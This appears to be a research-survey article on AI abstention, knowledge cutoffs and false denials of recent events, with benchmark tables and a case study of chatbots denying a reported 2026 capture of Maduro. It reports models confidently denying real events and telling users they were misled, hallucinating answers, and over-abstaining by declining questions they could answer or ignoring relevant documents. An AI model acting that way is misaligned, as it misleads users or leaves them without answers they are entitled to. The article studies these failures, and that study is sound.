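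Brzezinka's results show that a model can recognize a name without reliably knowing facts about the person. The smallest Polish model separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but a strict grader did not accept all five of its answers for any of the 42 famous athletes. The largest model had all five accepted for 19 athletes. Under a more lenient grader, which accepted omissions, the smallest model passed for 6 athletes and the largest for 33.

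In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided errors by whether the model had relied on the name in the question. They blocked the flow of information from the name to the answer and measured how much the predicted answer changed. If it changed more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error associated, and otherwise unassociated. For example, a model makes an associated error when it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city it strongly links with him, and an unassociated error when it picks Portland for Brenda Johnston, an unfamiliar name. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors on 12,293 questions.

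The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All five signals detected unassociated errors well, but only the probes did better than chance on associated ones, and not by much. The way Cheang and colleagues defined the two groups explains part of this difference, especially for attention to the name, but doesn't guarantee it in the other rows. They conclude that a model's activations mainly show whether it is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the result is true.

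This limits what training can achieve. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors. They used supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning should have similar difficulty, because it too needs some difference in the activations to connect with declining.

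Associated errors are also more common for famous subjects. They made up about 3 in 10 of Llama's errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, compared with about 1 in 100 on the least viewed. A chatbot that abstained whenever familiarity was low would still make many of these errors. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* points out that it would also decline more questions about obscure subjects.

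Some signals go beyond recognition of a name. In the chat version of an older Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that, just before the model replied, separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature responds to phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Brzezinka found that the consistency of five answers to the same question separated right from wrong answers about famous athletes with an AUROC of up to 0.87. However, Cheang and colleagues report that consistency checks also struggle with associated errors.

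### Events after the cutoff

Ferrando and colleagues also tested their features on 283 songs released after the models' cutoffs.

| Model | Songs that activated the unknown-name feature | Songs that activated the known-name feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |

In all three models, a new song was much more likely to activate the unknown-name feature than the known-name feature. This correlation shows that the titles were unfamiliar, not that the models recognized the songs as recent, since an obscure song from 1975 could produce the same activity. The unknown-name feature also did not activate for between a quarter and a half of the songs, possibly because some titles resemble older songs or consist of common phrases. To show that a model separates past from later events, a probe would have to distinguish new events from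 equally obscure old ones without relying on dates or other clues in the wording.

Many questions about recent events concern familiar people. A model with a 2024 cutoff has plenty of stored information about Nicolás Maduro but none about his capture in 2026. If other chatbots have a circuit like Claude 3.5 Haiku's, his name would tend to suppress the "can't answer" response, as Karpathy's did. This prediction is based on one model's circuit and doesn't establish why ChatGPT made its false denial. If it is right, a model would need another cue to abstain, such as a date in the question or a mismatch between the claim and what it has stored about the person.

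## Do refusals begin where the training data end?

If a chatbot abstains because it lacks knowledge, abstentions should become common around the date its training text ends. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) can test this, although its main purpose is to measure knowledge cutoffs.

### A test built from five years of news

Pęzik and colleagues grouped about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 by story and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions. People then chose 1,713 of them, about seven a week, whose answers nobody could have worked out before the news broke. They kept a question about who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, for example, but rejected questions like when Cinco de Mayo fell in 2021.

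The prompt included instructions for each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it did not know. Another language model compared each answer with the correct one and scored it 0 (no overlap), 1 (partial) or 2 (full agreement). It flagged refusals and evasive replies separately.

To find a model's cutoff, the researchers put its scores in order of date and ran an algorithm called PELT, which looks for sudden changes in the average. In its usual form, PELT divides the scores into periods so as to minimize

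sum of (score − average score of its period)² + C × (number of breaks)

where C is a fixed charge for each break. Splitting a period into parts with n₁ and n₂ questions lowers the sum by n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) times the squared difference between their averages. With 100 questions on each side, a fall from 1.5 to 0.5 lowers the sum by 50, whereas a fall of 0.1 lowers it by only 0.5. A suitable C therefore lets the algorithm ignore small fluctuations.

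The table gives the results for five models. The last column is the average score divided by the share of questions answered, assuming an abstention scores 0. Grok-4's second score is its average for 2025 on the test's online leaderboard.

| Model and date of events | Average score (0 to 2) | Declined | Average score of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4, to November 2024 | 1.67 | 6.5% | 1.79 |
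| Grok-4, from January 2025 | 0.04 | 77.0% | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, from December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 1.02 |
| gpt-oss-120b, to September 2023 | 0.72 | 5.9% | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120b, from September 2023 | 0.19 | 32.2% | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 27B, from May 2024 | 0.13 | 46.1% | 0.24 |
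| Gemma 3 4B, to January 2024 | 0.36 | 0.4% | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B, from January 2024 | 0.14 | 12.6% | 0.16 |

Every model for which the table allows a comparison abstained more often on questions past its knowledge cutoff, but the size of the increase varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4 declined almost all of these questions, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still tried to answer two-thirds of them and got most of those wrong.

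Claude Sonnet 4 also declined more in its middle period, when it had less knowledge than before, and its answers were as good as the earlier ones. A model that can identify the questions it would get wrong should behave this way. It may still have declined some questions it could have answered, but we can't check because it was never made to guess on those.

Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-120b were also often wrong about events well before their training cutoffs, yet they rarely declined to answer.

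Google's two Gemma models have 4 and 27 billion parameters, and the larger one declined far more questions about later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more likely to hallucinate about such events. Size can't be the only cause, because gpt-oss-120b is more than four times as large as Gemma 3 27B and declined less often.

Further training can also make a model less likely to decline. Mistral Small 3.2 declined nearly all questions about 2025, attempting only 15 and getting them all wrong. A version of the model given more pretraining earned at least partial credit on 47 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, so it must have attempted at least that many. Pęzik and colleagues attribute such scores to lucky guesses and grading errors.

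### Cliffs and slopes

Pęzik and colleagues list monthly scores for newer models on their online leaderboard, though none released after 2025. The main table shows how sharply each model's knowledge ends, but it does not include refusal rates.

| Model | Cutoff its developer states | How its monthly score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 1.57 in November 2024, 0.63 in December, 0.14 in January |
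| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 1.86 in May 2024, 0.91 in July, 0.36 in October, 0.03 in December |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 1.50 in December 2024, 0.62 in February 2025, 0 in June |

Each month has only about 30 questions, so small changes between months mean little, but Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge ended within about two months, while GPT-5's faded over more than half a year. A rule that declined every question after a single date would suit Gemini 3 Pro fairly well. It would suit GPT-5 less well, because an early date would block many questions the model could answer and a late one would let through many it couldn't.

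### The cutoff a model states

Pęzik and colleagues also asked the models for their own cutoff dates. The answers were often wrong by a year or more.

| Model | Cutoff the model states | Cutoff its developer states | Cutoff measured by the test | Declined after the measured cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2021 | October 2023 | September 2023 | 96% |
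| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | Late 2023 | November 2024 | Late 2024 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | November 2023 | August 2024 | May 2024 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

Pęzik and colleagues offer two explanations for gpt-oss-120b's early date. OpenAI may have trained it to be very cautious about what it claims to know, or the model may be poor at assessing itself. The model could instead have picked up the date from text. September 2021 was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and later training data probably contain many chatbot replies giving that date.

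These gaps are evidence that the models' stated cutoffs don't control which questions they decline. GPT-4o mini averaged 1.10 on events from 2022, slightly higher than its 1.06 for 2021. It would have scored close to zero for 2022 if it declined every question about events after its stated cutoff. Grok-4 averaged 1.52 on events from 2024, all of them later than its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged between 1.00 and 1.21 on events from each month from August to November 2024, well after its stated April cutoff.

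But this rules out only the possibility that the model decides what to decline by using the cutoff date it states. Rewards could teach a model to decline questions about late dates without teaching it to report the right cutoff. The model would start declining at roughly the dates where its answers began to fail in training, because abstaining began to receive more reward than answering there. It could then decline questions about 2025 and still say that its knowledge ends in 2023.

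### Dates or ignorance?

Rewards might teach a model to refuse questions based on their dates or to recognize when it doesn't know the answer, and the measurements can therefore be consistent with both. A few details help to tell the two apart.

Claude Sonnet 4 declined more questions after its scores dropped in February 2023, although neither the cutoff it states nor the one Anthropic gives is near that date. This is some evidence that the model declines when it senses that it doesn't know the answer. At least eleven of the models that Pęzik and colleagues tested, from nine companies, show a drop on 19 or 26 February. The researchers suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained Claude Sonnet 4 on text up to early 2023 and added only limited data later, but a shared cause, such as harder questions from that point on, seems more likely than nine companies changing their data in the same fortnight.

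Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, did badly on questions about events before January 2024 but declined only 0.4% of them. If ignorance alone made it decline, it should have declined many more. Its refusal rate rose to 12.6% only for later events, which suggests that it was reacting to late dates.

A date also seems to have affected whether GPT-4o answered when Paleka and colleagues asked it about the 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. It answered only after they told it that its cutoff was a month later. Its parameters were the same both times, so the stated cutoff must have made the difference. This is a single example from one model, and the date came from the prompt.

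*LLMLagBench* can't settle the question, partly because many of its questions contain dates. Of the eight acceptable questions that Pęzik and colleagues print as examples, five name the year of the event, and their refusal rates combine dated and undated questions. One undated example, about what Arthur Conan Doyle was doing according to the 1921 census, would make a good test by itself. The answer comes from news reports in January 2022, but the only date in the question is a century old. A model that refuses when it sees a recent date would probably guess, while one that recognizes when it doesn't know the answer should abstain.

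The prompt also invites abstention, which ordinary users' prompts rarely do. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) asked nine models more than 23,000 questions about events from 2015 to April 2025 in 23 regions, and their only instruction was to answer in a fixed format. Accuracy was fairly stable for events up to 2022 and fell for 2023 to 2025, when most of the models also declined significantly more often, even though the prompt didn't suggest it. However, the models' training cutoffs ranged from 2023 to August 2024, so they could have learned about some of the events in that last period.

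Almeida and colleagues found two exceptions to the general pattern. Sabiá-3, a model from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, declined unusually often even for events before its cutoff, which lowered its accuracy. Qwen2-72B, a Chinese model, declined more often when asked the same questions in languages other than English. Translation doesn't change the dates in a question, so a habit of declining based on dates alone can't explain Qwen2's behaviour. It may recall less in those languages, or its training in how to reply may have covered them poorly.

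Neither test isolates the effect of RLHF, since both compare finished models.

### How invented events could help

A test with invented events could separate the two explanations, because a researcher can give such an event any date. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) describes a set of preference pairs that would suit this purpose. It concerns a model with a stated cutoff of December 2035, and every question names an event that never happened:

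- About half of the events have dates from 2030 to 2035, inside the period the training data cover. The preferred reply says that the model's knowledge base has no record of the event.
- The others have dates from 2036 onward. The preferred reply says that the event falls after the cutoff.

For both kinds, the rejected reply confidently invents an answer. Training on all these pairs would teach a model to decline in both cases, whatever cue it relied on. A more informative experiment would train it only on the events from 2036 onward and test it on the earlier ones. If the model had learned to decline based only on the date, it would decline questions about an invented disaster in 2037 but make up details about one in 2033. The test should also include real events from both periods, because a model could otherwise pass by declining questions about any name it doesn't recognize.

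### Why one date is too simple

Before these tests existed, Cheng, Marone and colleagues showed in *Dated Data* (2024) that a single cutoff date can mislead even when the developer states it correctly. For sources that change over time, such as Wikipedia, they examined which version a model had learned best, and called that version's date the model's effective cutoff for the source.

To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured the perplexity of each version, which is

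exp(average of −log p)

where −log p is the pretraining loss for each token. A model that gave every token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower values mean that the text is easier for the model to predict, so the month with the lowest perplexity marks the effective cutoff.

The training data for RedPajama, an open model from 2023, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions of Wikipedia from around mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. New copies of the web contain many old pages, and the filters used to remove duplicates miss documents that differ only slightly, for instance in their citation numbers.

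Developers can influence the effective cutoff. Some older models were trained on three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest for that month. In a version trained without the extra copies, the low point was less sharp and came earlier.

A model like RedPajama may therefore have seen the current version of a fact in training and still give an old one. A habit of declining questions that mention recent dates would not prevent this, and neither would an ability to detect gaps in its knowledge. The same is true of undated questions about a leader who has since been replaced. In a medical example, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, but the model relied on older, less protective American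 limits and expressed no doubt.

### How "no record" becomes "it didn't happen"

When a question assumes that a surprising event took place, a model may deny the event rather than just say it has no information about it. The denial is often right if the event would have fallen within the period the model's training text covers. If United States forces had captured a president in 2022, thousands of documents would have mentioned it, so the lack of any mention is strong evidence that it didn't happen. But a lack of mentions isn't evidence against an event after the cutoff, because the training text ends before it.

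Let q be the chance that such a claim is true before the model considers what it has stored, and let m be the chance that a true event would be missing from the training text. A false claim leaves no record of the event either, so by Bayes' rule

chance that the claim is true, given no record = qm / (qm + 1 − q)

Suppose q is one half. For a major event inside the training period, m might be 0.001, and the chance that the claim is true falls to about 0.1%. For an event after the cutoff, m is 1, and the chance stays at 50%. If the question has no date, it may be unclear which case applies. But even if the model assigns only a one-in-five chance that a true event would be too recent for its training text, the claim has a 17% chance of being true, which is much too high for a flat denial.

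A model that denies an event after its cutoff is thus using reasoning that works only for earlier events. Preference training may encourage such denials, since raters reward a model for correcting false premises, as ChatGPT did with Columbus. GPT-4o's reply about the Biden meeting falls between a denial and an admission of ignorance. It said there was no public record of a meeting, which is a claim about the world, when it could have said "I have no record of a meeting", which describes only the model's knowledge and could have been true.

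### The Maduro test

Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* describes the best-known case of such a denial. Shortly before 9 am Eastern time on 3 January 2026, *Wired* asked four services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. The question did not include a date.

ChatGPT said that the capture had not happened and that Maduro was still in power. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, it said the user might think otherwise because of "sensational headlines" and misinformation on social media, among other things. The search service Perplexity also denied the event and suggested that any claims of it came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. It said its information about Maduro dated from late 2025 but still treated the user's premise as false. CJR warns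 that replies like these could persuade people that somebody has manipulated them.

*Wired* credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini with handling the question better. According to a Slashdot reader, Claude at the time generally identified some events as too recent for its training data and often searched without being told to, but sometimes it only said they were too recent and searched when told to. This is one user's impression, and it doesn't establish why Claude did well in *Wired*'s test.

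The test was tiny, with one question and one reported result for each service, all on free versions. A chatbot that denied the capture nine times out of ten would still have a 10% chance of passing. The services also change quickly. When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later, OpenAI had apparently fixed the problem. The test shows that a popular chatbot could deny a major event on the day it happened, but not how often chatbots do this or which is most reliable.

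Larger tests based on news have a different weakness, which Paleka and colleagues point out in forecasting tests. Questions written from news reports favour events that happened. A model could avoid false denials on such questions by accepting every premise, but it would then accept invented events too. To measure denial properly, a test would need both real and invented events from after the cutoff, and would have to count "I can't confirm that" separately from "that didn't happen". *LLMLagBench* doesn't make this distinction, because it puts refusals and evasive replies in a single category.

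### What web search changes

A chatbot with web search doesn't need to decline most questions about recent events, but it does need to detect when a search is needed. Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't search for every question. CJR reports that automated systems trigger searches based on signals from the prompt and its context, and that companies don't disclose how these systems work.

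We can describe the choice with the same kind of scoring used for abstention. Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1, and a search costs k points. If the chance of a right answer is p without a search and s with one, searching pays when

2 × (s − p) > k

Suppose s is 0.97 and k is 0.1. If the system estimates p at 0.95, the expected gain from searching is 0.04 points, which is less than k, so it won't search. But if an event after the cutoff has changed the answer, the true p may be close to zero, and searching would have gained about 1.9 points. A model's confidence can therefore lead it both to deny a real event and to skip the search that would have corrected it.

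*Wired* said the failures were expected of models with a knowledge cutoff. CJR disagrees and calls the failure to search a product defect, because the companies advertise up-to-date answers. Perplexity told *Wired* that it made its mistake because its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that the system then used fewer resources on the reply. If so, even a model that is good at detecting gaps in its knowledge could have failed, because another part of the system had made the decision.

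### When the documents don't help

Searching more often would not solve everything, because a search may return nothing useful. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how unhelpful results affect whether a model declines to answer. They first identified which short factual questions a model could answer from memory, then asked the questions again with no documents, with ten irrelevant ones, or with one relevant document among nine irrelevant ones. They chose irrelevant documents that resembled the question, as poor search results often do.

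The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-7B without extra training and after each of two kinds of fine-tuning. R-Tuning trains the model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong. The other method does the same but includes irrelevant documents in the training prompts. The column for questions the model couldn't answer is calculated from the published rates.

| Training and documents | Declined, of questions it could answer from memory | Declined, of questions it couldn't | Right, as a share of answers given |
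|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, no documents | 0% | 5% | 41% |
| No extra training, all irrelevant | 36% | 37% | 17% |
| No extra training, one relevant | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| R-Tuning, no documents | 11% | 28% | 40% |
| R-Tuning, all irrelevant | 68% | 76% | 29% |
| R-Tuning, one relevant | 7% | 7% | 85% |
| Trained with irrelevant documents, no documents | 4% | 17% | 45% |
| Trained with irrelevant documents, all irrelevant | 27% | 58% | 58% |
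| Trained with irrelevant documents, one relevant | 17% | 29% | 84% |

When given irrelevant documents, the original model declined much more often, but it now declined questions it could answer almost as often as those it couldn't. The answers it still gave also got worse, probably because it took false answers from the documents.

R-Tuning made the over-abstention worse. When given irrelevant documents, the model declined more than two thirds of the questions it could have answered from memory. Training with irrelevant documents worked better, and the model then declined questions it couldn't answer about twice as often as those it could. But when given a relevant document, that model also declined 29% of the questions it couldn't answer from memory, although declining was then usually a mistake. Zhou and colleagues explain that models trained to refuse can ignore helpful evidence and decline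 because they don't know the answer themselves.

This is a serious drawback for questions about recent events, which the model can answer only from search results. An abstention that was correct without search becomes an error once search returns the answer. Preference training could encourage the same mistake if raters rewarded abstentions only in conversations without documents, though Zhou and colleagues' main results concern supervised fine-tuning and don't test this.

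Another method compares how uncertain the model is with and without the documents. If the model seems to know the answer already, it can ignore the documents and answer from memory. If the documents seem to help, it can use them. It considers abstaining only when neither source is good enough. When the original model was given ten irrelevant documents, over-abstention fell from 77% with a single uncertainty threshold to 28% with this method, and the share of replies that were either right answers or proper abstentions rose from 44% to 52%.

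The researchers tuned the thresholds for this artificial case, in which every document was irrelevant. Search results about a breaking story are more varied. In the first hours after the raid on Caracas, a search could have returned old articles describing Maduro as president alongside new ones reporting his capture. A model would then have to choose between them, and what it learned in training would match the old ones.
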